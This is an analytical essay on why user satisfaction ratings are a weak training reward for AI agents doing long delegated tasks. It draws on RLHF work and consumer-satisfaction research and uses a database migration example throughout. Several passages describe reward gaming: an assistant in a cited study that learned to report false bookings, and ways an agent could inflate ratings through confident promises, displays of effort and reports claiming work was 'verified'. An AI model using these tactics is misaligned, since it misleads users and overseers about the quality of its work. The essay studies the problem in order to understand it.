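# Why user satisfaction is a weak training signal for long delegated tasks

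## Satisfaction scores as a training reward, and why delegated work is hard to judge

User satisfaction is a person's own evaluation of a product or service. Companies have long collected it through ratings, surveys and complaints. AI developers now also convert users' reactions into a number, the reward, and train models to behave in ways that earn more of it. Chatbot users can usually read the whole answer they rate. An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools such as a command line or a browser. It may take hundreds of steps over hours or days before it returns a result and a report, and the user who delegated the task judges the work mainly by these.

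Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to move 5,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. Two days later, the agent returns a tidy report listing the steps it completed. The website works, and staff can look customers up. But 100 records are missing from the new database, and the agent set up a nightly backup that it never tried restoring anything from. The owner doesn't know about either problem and gives five stars. Training treats this rating as a measure of quality, meaning how well the work serves the owner's aims in the view of an informed judge with full access to it. The rating accurately measures how pleased the owner is, but it overstates the quality of the work.

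### How five stars change a model

A star rating is explicit feedback, meaning the user gives it in response to a request. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected such ratings on OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window invited the user to give it one to five stars. Users responded about 5% of the time, and the average rating was 4.07. The researchers then trained a model to predict the missing ratings from features of the session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a repository. The best version's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. The researchers used the ratings and predictions to compare agent designs rather than to train agents, but a developer who wants to train on ratings faces the same scarcity.

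So developers also read implicit feedback, which is behaviour the user didn't intend as a rating. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied senior software engineers' working conversations with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative towards the work before it. Accepting a result and adding a new requirement implies approval, while restating the same request in other words implies rejection. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People complain when something breaks and otherwise carry on, and the labelling model had instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar practice at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether the agent's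 edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The migration passes both tests, because the new database stays in place and the owner's next message is about a mailing list.

The developer then has to turn these traces into a reward, and one way is to train a second model. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences they have collected, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". The preferences traditionally come from paid annotators, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used feedback from ordinary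 users of Meta's chatbot, who could tap a heart under a response. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a response would earn a heart. Such a model can score answers no user has seen, but its only information about quality comes from users' taps. If it were fitted to ratings from many owners like this one, it would learn which migrations look like five-star work to an owner.

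Other developers skip the reward model. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, offers the simplest worked case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

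0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. A model trained on this reward therefore comes to show suggestions that have at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance. (The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated.) Whether the code is any good enters the sum only through the programmer's decision to accept it. For a line or two of code on the screen in front of a professional, that may be enough.

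The Qwen Team also trained directly on users' reactions. They argued that a reward model reduces diverse intentions to a fixed, lossy proxy, which a stronger agent will learn to exploit. Their method gives one label, positive or negative, to everything the agent produced in response to one user request, and training then makes all of it more or less probable. In the migration, a single positive label would cover the careful matching of old fields to new ones, the restore test that was never run, and the pleasant report.

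Another option is to train on the final version of users' work instead of their verdicts. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud to produce the code that remained in the editor after the programmer had finished with that spot. They reason that professionals are responsible for the outcome and will therefore correct a flawed suggestion until it is right. The owner of the small firm is also responsible for the outcome, but has corrected nothing because nothing looked wrong. Training on the final version would therefore treat the database with 100 missing customers as the correct answer.

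Whatever the source of the reward, the update works in roughly the same way. The model produces varied behaviour, the developer records the reward for each piece of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely in similar situations. Each training cycle at Cursor draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so no single owner has much effect. The agent learns from the pattern across many owners. If few of them can tell a complete migration from one that is 98% complete, agents that skip the final count will receive as much reward as agents that perform it.

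### Why developers want this data

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) lists three attractions of user feedback before turning to the dangers. It is free, it fits the commercial aim of pleasing customers, and it promises models that adapt to each person. User feedback is also plentiful, since Cursor's Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day.

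The alternatives to satisfaction scores also have defects. Paid annotators follow guidelines and may not share users' priorities, as Han and colleagues point out. Automatic tests give clear results, but researchers must rewrite tasks to suit the tests or discard those that don't fit, so the training tasks become less like the work people actually bring. Simulated users are another substitute, but a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they use.

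A better argument than cost for using satisfaction scores is that the user is the one who wanted the work done. *The Verification Horizon* calls users "the most faithful verifiers" for this reason, and it is plainly right about aims. Only the owner can say whether the new system suits the way the firm works, but owning the firm doesn't help them tell whether 5,000 records arrived. The users in the Qwen Team's data were also senior engineers, reacting turn by turn to code they could read, so they were about as well placed to check the work as any users are likely to be.

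### What the owner can judge, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can evaluate before purchase, now called search attributes, from those the buyer can evaluate only afterwards, called experience attributes. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence attributes, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, illustrate all three with a restaurant meal. The diner can read the price before ordering and judge the taste while eating, but even then cannot verify that the ingredients were organic. Most products combine the three kinds of attribute, and so does the migration.

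| Feature of the migration | Type | When this owner can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price, promised finishing date | Search | Before handing over the job |
| Clarity of the report | Experience | On reading it |
| Website works, staff can find customers | Experience | In the first days of use |
| All 5,000 records arrived | Credence | Perhaps months later, when a missing customer calls |
| The backup can be restored | Credence | After a failure, when it is too late |
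| The firm needed so large a system | Credence | Possibly never |

Which label fits a feature depends on who is judging it. A database administrator would find the loss in minutes by comparing the number of records in the old and new systems, but the owner doesn't know that this check exists and so can't discover the loss. Similarly, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there may be no credence problem.

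Their analysis of repairs also shows where delegated computer work is harder to judge than the textbook case of a car repair. A customer collecting a car can see whether the fault is gone, but if it is, the customer cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a needlessly expensive one. The customer can usually tell if the mechanic did too little, because the car still does not run. In the migration, the firm cannot see that work is missing, because the site runs equally well with a tested or an untested backup until the firm needs the backup.

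People sometimes comment on qualities they cannot assess when they review a service. Lantzy and colleagues examined 158 reviews on Yelp, a consumer review site, and found that reviews of doctors and mechanics said more about credence attributes, which customers cannot check, than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners did. The reviews of doctors and mechanics also made more claims without support. The sample was small and came from one city, but the researchers suggest a plausible motive, which is that people want to comment on what matters most, even though they cannot check it in these services. A star rating gives even less information than a written review, because it does not record which features the user had in mind.

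### Noisy, biased and gameable signals

People who call user feedback a weak signal may mean different things. One is that the feedback is noisy, meaning that its errors are random. For example, one user might tap four stars instead of five by accident, and another might be in a bad mood. These errors cancel out over many ratings, so the remedy is more data.

A signal is biased when its errors tend in the same direction. If nearly every owner overlooks lost records, nearly every incomplete migration gets too high a score, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong average more precise. Giving every job one star too many would do little harm, because training depends on how good and bad behaviour rank, and the ranking would stay the same. The damage comes from errors that favour some kinds of behaviour over others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a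 live product, describes one such error. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final, concrete answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to score verbose answers above clarifying questions. This bias counts against an agent that stops on the first morning to ask what it should do with records in an outdated format, even though asking may prevent the loss in the example.

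Finally, a signal is gameable when the agent's own behaviour can produce the error. A report stating that all records have been "migrated and verified" will probably raise the owner's rating whether or not it is true. Williams and colleagues simulated this with a booking assistant that received an error message the user could not see. Training on the user's feedback taught the assistant to announce a successful booking anyway. The model need not have intended to deceive, because false good news received higher ratings than true bad news and the algorithm reinforced whatever was rated highest. Unlike ordinary bias, gaming grows with training, because training rewards the agent for producing the error.

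People often use "noisy" to describe all of this. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) call implicit feedback a noisy learning signal. They found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Random error could explain this pattern, since hard questions may need a cleaner signal, but so could users consistently misjudging long answers. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, and this result alone is not enough to tell.

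### A claim that evidence could refute

The example suggests a general thesis: the less of a result's quality the user can check, the less the user's satisfaction says about that quality. A toy model makes it more exact. Let quality Q be the sum of a part V that the user can check and a hidden part H, and let satisfaction S be V plus an error E. If V, H and E vary independently of one another, the squared correlation between satisfaction and quality is

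r² = [var(V) / (var(V) + var(H))] × [var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))].

The first factor is the share of the variation in quality that users can check. The second is how reliably their ratings reflect what they have checked. Averaging many ratings of the same work removes random error and moves the second factor towards 1, but does not change the first. If half the variation in quality is hidden, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71 however many people rate the work, and if four fifths is hidden, it cannot exceed 0.45.

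The most doubtful assumption is that V and H are independent. An agent that is competent at one part of a job may be competent at the rest, so one that builds a working site may also tend to count the records. In that case visible quality is evidence of hidden quality, and satisfaction is more informative than the formula implies. This is the most plausible reason the thesis could be false, or true but unimportant, and only studies that measure quality separately from the user's opinion can settle it. Training might also weaken the link between visible and hidden quality if it rewards effort only on the visible part.

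By contrast, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect feedback to become rarer "but also crisper" as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is partly right, since a shop owner can assess a finished website more easily than a fragment of its code. But the prediction depends on how much of the outcome the user can see. In the migration, the owner gave a crisp judgment of a complete outcome but was wrong about the records and the backup.

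## How expectations shape satisfaction when the result cannot be checked

The owner's five-star rating depended partly on what they had expected. An owner who feared a week of disruption would be delighted with a website that works after two days, while one who expected the job to finish overnight might give the same result three stars. Marketing researchers have studied this effect since the 1960s, and their standard explanation is expectancy-disconfirmation theory.

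### Satisfaction as a comparison

Richard Oliver, a marketing scholar, developed expectation-disconfirmation theory in papers published in 1977 and 1980. Its four variables are expectations, perceived performance, disconfirmation and satisfaction. Expectations are what the customer predicts before using a product, and perceived performance is how well the customer thinks it worked. Disconfirmation is the difference between the two, which is positive when the product beats the expectation and negative when it falls short. Satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the disconfirmation. Oliver based this on adaptation level theory in psychology, which holds that people judge a new experience by how far it departs from a baseline set by earlier ones. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) tested the theory in a two-stage field study of people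 who did and did not get a flu shot. Someone who stays well all winter can't know whether the shot was the reason, so their view of how well it worked has to be based partly on something other than the result.

In 1982 Gilbert Churchill and Carol Surprenant tested the theory by experiment, varying both what people expected and how well the product worked. The results differed between their two products, a plant and a video disc player. *Appendix W1*, the supplement to a later meta-analysis, lists a correlation between disconfirmation and satisfaction of 0.16 in one sample, of 126 people, and 0.61 in the other, of 180. Expectations correlated weakly with satisfaction in both samples, at 0.09 and 0.18.

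A meta-analysis pools many studies to estimate an average effect. David Szymanski and David Henard published one on satisfaction in 2001, covering 50 studies. They put the average correlation with satisfaction at 0.46 for disconfirmation and 0.27 for expectations, though the second figure rested on only eight studies. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, drew on 130 publications and found 0.60 for disconfirmation, 0.65 for perceived performance and 0.29 for expectations. (The 2001 figures include a correction for unreliable questionnaires. Without it they are 0.39 and 0.19.)

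The figure for disconfirmation is weaker evidence than it looks. Most studies measure disconfirmation by asking customers afterwards whether the product was better or worse than expected, at the same time as they ask about satisfaction. In 11 of Schiebler's 113 samples, the two answers had a correlation of 0.80 or more, about what one would expect from two versions of the same question. Schiebler also found a slightly positive correlation, 0.12, between expectations and disconfirmation, although higher expectations should make disappointment more likely. *I Expected More From You* (Penning de Vries and Knies, 2023) reports a similar problem in two preregistered experiments on employees' satisfaction with their supervisors' support. The mismatch that participants perceived between expectation and performance affected their satisfaction, but the mismatch that the researchers created did not.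 Perhaps people who are pleased report that things went better than expected, whatever they expected at the start.

Perceived performance has firmer support. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, a 1988 laboratory experiment by David Tse and Peter Wilton, found that it influences satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectations and disconfirmation. But perceived performance is usually measured by asking customers in a questionnaire. Its correlation of 0.65 with satisfaction means that people who think the work is good tend to be pleased with it, but doesn't establish whether they are right about the work.

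### Assimilation and contrast

In Schiebler's example, a craftsman hands a piece of work to a customer, who asks, "Honestly, is this piece very high-quality?" Whether the craftsman should praise the work or be modest about it depends on which of two effects is stronger. One is assimilation, in which the customer's perception drifts towards the expectation, so praise helps. The other is contrast, in which the customer exaggerates the gap between perception and expectation, so praise makes any shortfall feel worse.

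Researchers have found that high expectations can either lower people's ratings of a product (contrast) or raise them (assimilation). In a 1965 experiment by Richard Cardozo, people who had made little effort to obtain a pen rated it lower if they had expected more of it, while people who had made more effort rated it higher. Rolph Anderson proposed in 1973 that the effect depends on the size of the gap between the product and what people expected. He found experimental evidence that people shift their ratings toward their expectations when the gap is small and exaggerate the gap when it is large.

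Across the literature, assimilation seems to be stronger than contrast. Schiebler found that people with higher expectations are usually more satisfied, whereas they would be less satisfied if contrast dominated. Part of this may be because people expect more from products that really are better. The experiments are more informative because researchers controlled the expectations, the performance or both. The correlation there was smaller but still positive, at 0.18 across 26 samples. Schiebler's own online experiment found no effect of expectations, so assimilation isn't universal.

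One explanation for the drift is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A buyer who finds a chosen product disappointing can reduce the discomfort by judging it more kindly. But the buyer must first notice the shortfall, and the owner of the database never did. John Deighton proposed a second explanation in 1984, which Stephen Hoch and Young-Won Ha developed in 1986. People treat an expectation as a hypothesis and favour evidence that confirms it. This fits the owner better. An owner who expects a complete migration looks up three customers, finds them, and concludes that the records have arrived. With 100 of the 5,000 records missing, three random lookups would all succeed 94% of the time.

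This kind of hypothesis testing should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Youjae Yi in 1993 and Prashanth Nyer in 1996 found stronger assimilation when the experience was ambiguous. Schiebler's meta-analysis is consistent with this, with a correlation between expectations and satisfaction of 0.33 for services and 0.23 for products, which are usually easier to judge. When customers cannot see a product's effect at all, as with hand sanitiser, they have little besides their expectations to judge it by. *Revealing the Actual Roles of Expectations in Consumer Satisfaction* argues that, for credence goods in general, expectations become a major determinant of how well the good seems to perform. Contrast does not occur in such cases, because people have to see a gap between expectations and performance before they can exaggerate it.

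Professional services provide a counterexample. *Modeling the Determinants of Customer Satisfaction for Business-to-Business Professional Services*, by Patterson, Johnson and Spreng, reports a two-stage survey of business clients. Across 128 clients, the correlation between expectations and satisfaction was only 0.07, while that between perceived performance and satisfaction was 0.87. This is surprising because clients often struggle to judge professional advice, so their expectations should have had a strong influence. The clients evidently based their view of the work on something other than their initial expectations. They may have judged the advice well, or they may have relied on the advisers' manner and the look of the final report. The correlations don't show which, because "performance" here means the clients' own rating of it.

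### A worked model

A toy model can combine the two ways in which expectations act. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and no study has estimated it. Let Q be the quality of the work and E the user's expectation, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and let w, between 0 and 1, be how far the user can check the work. Perceived performance is

P = wQ + (1 − w)E.

A user who can check everything (w = 1) perceives the true quality, and a user who can check nothing (w = 0) perceives whatever they expected. The second term is the assimilation. Satisfaction is

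S = aP + d(P − E),

where a is the weight on perceived performance and d the weight on disconfirmation. The disconfirmation term penalises a shortfall from what the user expected. Since P − E equals w(Q − E), substituting gives

S = (a + d)wQ + [a − (a + d)w]E.

One extra point of quality therefore raises satisfaction by (a + d)w. Suppose a and d are both 0.5, the user expects a 6, and the agent delivers either poor work (Q = 3) or good work (Q = 8).

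| How much the user can check | Satisfaction with poor work | Satisfaction with good work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of it (w = 0.9) | 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Very little (w = 0.1) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Only differences between ratings matter, because the satisfaction scale has no natural zero. An improvement that raises the first user's rating by 4.5 points raises the second user's by half a point. Random noise can easily hide a half-point difference in a single rating, and averaging many ratings recovers it only if nothing else that affects ratings differs between good and poor work.

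Expectations might differ, and their effect on satisfaction depends on w. The bracketed coefficient of E is negative when w is above a/(a + d) and positive when w is below it. With these numbers, that threshold is one half. Raising the expectation by one point lowers satisfaction by 0.4 points when w is 0.9 and raises it by 0.4 points when w is 0.1. So if an agent persuades the second user to expect an 8 instead of a 6, satisfaction with the poor work rises from 2.7 to 3.5, which is higher than the score the good work received from a user who expected a 6.

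The model is linear, so it omits the threshold Anderson proposed, at which a large gap starts to feel worse than a small one. It also uses a single value of w for the whole job, although the owner can check the website's speed almost perfectly and the number of records hardly at all. Finally, it lets expectations vary independently of quality, but a user who knows an agent well may expect roughly what it delivers.

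### Who sets the expectation

In 1993 William Boulding and colleagues distinguished what customers think will happen from what they think should happen. Using a laboratory experiment and a field study, they found that higher "will" expectations raised perceived service quality, while higher "should" expectations lowered it. On this account, a provider gains by sounding confident about what it will deliver while discouraging customers from believing they are entitled to more.

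Later evidence supports the distinction, though not every detail. *Roles of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Evaluation of Pharmacist Consultation Services* describes an experiment that varied both kinds of expectation and the performance itself, each at two levels. The two kinds of expectation played different roles in patients' evaluations. In Schiebler's meta-analysis, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.29 with "will" expectations and 0.15 with "should" expectations, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Because the correlation for "should" expectations is also positive, the evidence for lowering them is weaker than the evidence for raising "will" expectations.

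The opposite strategy, understating quality, works when customers can see that the result is better than they expected. Praveen Kopalle and Donald Lehmann reported in 2001 that people tend to expect less if their satisfaction depends strongly on disconfirmation, the gap between what they expected and what they got.

Providers have the most influence over expectations when the service is new to the customer. *The impact of involvement on satisfaction for new, nontraditional, credence‐based service offerings* (Prenshaw, Kovar and Gladden Burke, 2006) advises providers of such services to spell out the important features and give highly involved customers tangible information about outcomes. For less involved customers, it recommends emotional appeals and an emphasis on the provider's own qualities. Similarly, an owner who has never migrated a database learns most of what they know about a good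 migration from the agent's opening plan.

An agent that writes the plan, the time estimate and the caveats helps set the standard by which the owner will judge it. Suppose the plan promises to copy and verify all 5,000 records within four days. If the agent finishes in two, that looks impressive, even if two days was always the likely figure. The confident promise to verify every record also raises satisfaction, because the owner can't check whether the agent kept it. If this model of satisfaction is roughly right, the agent gets the best rating by promising cautiously where the owner can check the result and confidently where the owner can't.

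In the model, an honest caveat reduces the owner's satisfaction with the agent. A warning that records in an outdated format might not transfer lowers the owner's expectation of the part they can't inspect, so they are less satisfied even if the agent goes on to transfer every record. A vaguer remark that some loss is normal in any migration could help the agent, because it lowers what the owner thinks should happen and so softens their reaction if they discover a loss. These effects follow from the model and from Boulding's distinction, but no experiment cited here tested them on agents' plans.

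The final report can also influence satisfaction, because a user who rates the work at the end compares it with what they remember expecting. Schiebler found a correlation of 0.40 between expectations and satisfaction in surveys that asked about both afterwards, compared with 0.27 in surveys that recorded expectations beforehand. Faulty memory probably explains part of the difference. An owner who reads that the agent has moved "all active customers, as planned" may no longer remember that the plan was to move all 5,000.

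### Placebo effects of AI descriptions

Developers also shape expectations through how they describe their products. When a description improves people's experience of an unchanged product, researchers call this a placebo effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one by Thomas Kosch and colleagues, people who believed that an AI system was adapting a task to them rated their performance higher both before and after the task, although their measured performance did not change. In another, by Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns, players reported more immersion in a game after hearing that it contained adaptive AI. Other studies, using standard usability and workload questionnaires, found no difference.

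Von Felten and colleagues then ran a test with an ordinary computer mouse. Each of 28 participants clicked on targets 675 times across three conditions. In one, the researchers described the mouse accurately. In another, they said predictive AI was correcting its movements, and in the third, they said AI was adjusting it to signals from a sensor under the participant's left hand. Neither AI feature existed, but the researchers staged a small setup error to make the story convincing, and no participant suspected the deception.

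The descriptions raised expectations a great deal. Before each round, participants rated how well they expected to do compared with the other configurations. Their ratings averaged 3.61 out of 7 for the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.64 for the two "AI" versions. After use, workload and usability scores showed no reliable improvement. Usability was lowest for the version with the sensor, though that drop was not statistically reliable either. Speed and accuracy barely changed. Yet in interviews some participants described the predictive version as "smoother" and "faster", so the false belief affected how they talked about the experience.

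This result counts against the claim that a label alone makes people satisfied, but it is much weaker evidence about delegated work. People who use a mouse every day feel the result of each click immediately, so w is close to 1 and the model predicts that raised expectations won't lift satisfaction. The study also had only 28 participants, which was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could easily have missed small ones. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI models, places the placebo effect in settings where quality is subjective or hard to validate, and hypothesizes that a model's advertised performance influences users' satisfaction. A direct test for agents would give two groups the same migration with the same missing records and vary only the description of the agent.

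### What experienced users can learn

These effects may apply mainly to beginners. Someone who has delegated fifty jobs to an agent has seen which promised results it delivers, and should discount the other promises. If so, inflated expectations would become more accurate with experience, and a developer could simply give more weight to ratings from experienced users.

The objection holds where users find out what happened. Suppose that after each job the user moves their expectation halfway towards the performance they perceived. Because P − E equals w(Q − E), the gap between expectation and true quality shrinks by 45% per job when w is 0.9, but by only 5% when w is 0.1. Halving the gap therefore takes two jobs in the first case and fourteen in the second, by which time the developer may have replaced the agent with a new version. If the user can check nothing, the gap never closes, because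 every job seems to turn out exactly as expected.

Such experience may even make matters worse. Schiebler notes that people hold expectations more confidently when they come from direct experience, and suggests that confident expectations produce stronger assimilation. Consistent with this, the correlation between expectations and satisfaction was 0.34 in field studies, where people usually had direct experience, and 0.19 in the laboratory, though field studies also differ from laboratory ones in other ways. An owner who has seen ten migrations that looked perfect will feel justified in trusting the eleventh, even though all ten may have been incomplete.

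*Why expectations do or do not change after expectation violation* (2021) reviews seven theories of how people respond to events that contradict their expectations, and finds that such events do not always change those expectations. *Coping with failures* (2025) describes one common response, called immunisation, in which people ignore or play down the contrary information. This is easy to do with delegated work because evidence of failure can arrive late and have a more obvious explanation. For example, if a customer whose record was lost in a migration calls eight months later, the owner may blame a clerk's typing error rather than a migration that seemed to go well.

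Users could also learn from other people. A friend's firm might lose its records, or a consultant might audit the database and publish the result. Reviews by other owners are less useful, because most of those owners couldn't see the problem either. But learning that an agent is less reliable than it seems does not tell the owner which jobs went wrong. Suppose the owner's expectation falls from 6 to 5 after a friend's bad experience. With w at 0.1, satisfaction falls by 0.4 for both good and poor migrations, so the difference between them is still 0.5. The developer would see lower ratings overall, which might help in comparing this agent with another, but the ratings would be no better at distinguishing complete migrations from incomplete ones during training.

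That requires experience to change how the owner checks the work. An owner who once lost records and now compares the totals after every migration has raised w for that part of the job, and will give a lower rating when the totals don't match.

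## How presentation stands in for quality

An owner who never compares the record totals still forms an opinion about whether the migration was complete. That opinion comes partly from their expectations and partly from what they can see, such as a well-organised report, a quick reply or a website that loads. People routinely infer hidden features from visible ones, often with some justification. A mechanic with a tidy workshop, for example, may well be careful with brakes. Service researchers have studied this habit since the 1980s, largely to advise firms on how to benefit from it.

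### The outcome and the manner of delivery

*A Service Quality Model and its Marketing Implications* (Grönroos, 1984) divides service quality into technical quality, which is what the customer is left with when the service is over, and functional quality, which is how the provider delivered the service. In the migration, the database, the website and the backup are the technical quality. The speed, the tone of the progress messages and the layout of the report are the functional quality. After a test on a sample of business executives, Grönroos concluded that functional quality is a very important part of how customers perceive a service, and that the two kinds of quality affect each other.

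In *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research*, Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1985) listed ten things that customers consider and sorted them into search, experience and credence attributes. Most were experience attributes, but the provider's competence and the customer's security were credence attributes. The researchers thought that customers mostly rely on what they can experience.

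Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988), in *SERVQUAL*, turned the list into a questionnaire that became the standard instrument in the field. They started with 97 questions and kept 22, in five groups. Customers rate what a firm of that kind should offer and how the actual firm performed. The score measures disconfirmation by subtracting the expectation from the perception. The last column below adds an example of what an agent could supply under each heading.

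| Dimension | Questions | What customers rate | What an agent could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangibles | 4 | Look of premises, equipment and staff | A well-laid-out report |
| Reliability | 5 | Kept promises, punctuality, accurate records | Delivery on the promised day |
| Responsiveness | 4 | Prompt service, willingness to help | Fast answers to messages |
| Assurance | 4 | Trustworthy, courteous staff | A polite, confident tone |
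| Empathy | 5 | Individual attention | Remarks about the owner's own business |

Competence and security are now part of "assurance", which covers employees' knowledge and courtesy and their ability to inspire trust. So the questionnaire measures these two attributes, which customers can't judge, partly by how much confidence the staff inspire. Reliability comes closest to measuring the outcome, but the owner of the migrated database would give a high score even on its question about whether the firm keeps accurate records.

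The best-known criticism of SERVQUAL was that it subtracted customers' expectations from their perceptions of the service. In 1992 Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor surveyed 660 customers of banks, pest controllers, dry cleaners and fast-food restaurants, and found that perceptions alone predicted overall quality ratings better than the difference did. Their replacement, SERVPERF, dropped the questions about expectations but kept the same 22 about performance, so it covers the outcome of the service as little as SERVQUAL does.

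Other critics challenged the SERVQUAL questions themselves. In 1993, Michael Richard and Arthur Allaway tested an adapted version of SERVQUAL on Domino's Pizza customers. The SERVQUAL questions explained 45% of the variation in customers' choices, and adding six questions about the pizza raised this to 71.5%. Kang and James (2004), in *Service quality dimensions*, surveyed mobile phone customers and found that Grönroos's model, which includes a technical dimension, described their perceptions better than a model limited to delivery. They also found that the firm's image filters how customers perceive the rest.

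These results count in favor of satisfaction scores, because they show that customers care about outcomes, not just good manners. But the added questions still record the customer's opinion of the outcome, and one of the six was about superior ingredients, which a diner can hardly verify. When customers can't check a feature like this, their answers about the outcome may again reflect how it was delivered.

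### Visible effort

The strongest evidence that presentation influences judgments of quality comes from experiments that hold the outcome fixed. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search an imitation travel website for the same trip. Everyone received identical results, either at once or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, some people saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, which included a question about quality, the people who watched the work gave the service an average of 5.36 and the others gave it 4.96, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

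In a second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one of which gave its results instantly. When the slower site showed its work, 62% of people preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

People who watched the site work thought the service had tried harder, felt more grateful, and valued it more. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that the display informs people about how much work a search involves. To test that idea, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the site would search 100 others, and showed them the list. After a 30-second wait, these participants valued the service at 4.49, compared with 5.13 for those who watched the animation and 3.82 for those who saw only the bar. Yet the participants with the list believed that the site had searched the most sites,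 53 on average against 28 for the animation group. A high rating after a display of effort may therefore partly express gratitude, which is a poor measure of how good the database is.

The amount of real work mattered surprisingly little. In a fourth experiment the site searched either 3 or 36 others, and this had no reliable effect on perceived value, whereas the display raised both value and satisfaction. (The display's advantage was clear with 36 sites and small and uncertain with 3, so real work may still have played some part.)

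The effect reversed when the result was visibly poor. On an imitation dating site, 280 people received a "perfect match" with the same compatibility score but a more or less attractive photograph. After a 15-second wait, the display of effort raised the average rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photo was attractive and lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when it was unattractive. Buell and Norton compare this to an attentive waiter who brings horrible food. The owner of the migrated database has no comparable visible sign of a poor result, so the display of effort keeps its full effect.

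An agent can easily display effort. A scrolling log with lines such as "validating record 4,112" has the same effect for a migration as the list of airlines had for a flight search, whether or not the validation would catch anything. However, the waits in these experiments lasted a minute at most. Few owners would watch a log for two days, so the nearest equivalent is probably a final report that lists everything the agent did.

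### Correct answers where the client can check

Showing effort can earn trust, and so can being right about something the client understands. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) studied this in financial advice in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, an early version of the article *First Impressions Matter*. They showed each of 1,274 Australians videos of two advisers played by actors. The advisers disagreed on four topics, and each time one was right and the other wrong. Participants chose whose advice to follow, and correct choices earned entries in a prize draw.

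The two easy topics were whether to use an inheritance to pay off credit card debt and whether to merge several retirement accounts. The two harder ones were spreading money across different shares and fees on index funds that all track the same market. In a pretest with 240 other people, more than 90% recognised the good advice about debt, but 38% to 48% mistook the bad advice about fund fees for good advice.

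Participants received the topics, and the good and bad advice, in different orders. Some advisers gave good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on both hard topics, and finally good advice on the other easy one. Participants rated them about as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers who were right all four times. Other advisers did the reverse, giving bad advice on the easy topics and good advice on the hard ones. They were also right half the time, but participants trusted them less than any other advisers except those who were always wrong.

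It isn't foolish to trust someone more after they get an easy question right, since such an adviser is probably better than average on hard questions too. The mistake comes afterwards, and a model by Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson makes it precise. Let λ be the client's belief that the adviser is good. Suppose a good adviser gives sound advice with probability s and a bad one with probability 1 − s. After advice that the client can recognise as sound, the belief should rise to

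λ′ = sλ / [sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ)].

If s is 0.75 and the client starts at 0.5, one sound answer raises the client's belief to 0.75. The adviser then gives three pieces of advice that the client can't evaluate. A rational client learns nothing from them and stays at 0.75. A client with confirmation bias takes each one as support for what they already believe, so their belief climbs to 0.90, then 0.96, then 0.99, even though they understood only the first answer.

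Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, fitted this model to a new experiment with 2,003 people and estimated that 63% of them updated in the biased way. In one worked case, the biased client would pay $176 more for the preferred adviser after one clear piece of good advice, and $214 more after three more pieces they couldn't judge. The 63% estimate relies on the simplifying assumption that every client is either fully rational or fully biased.

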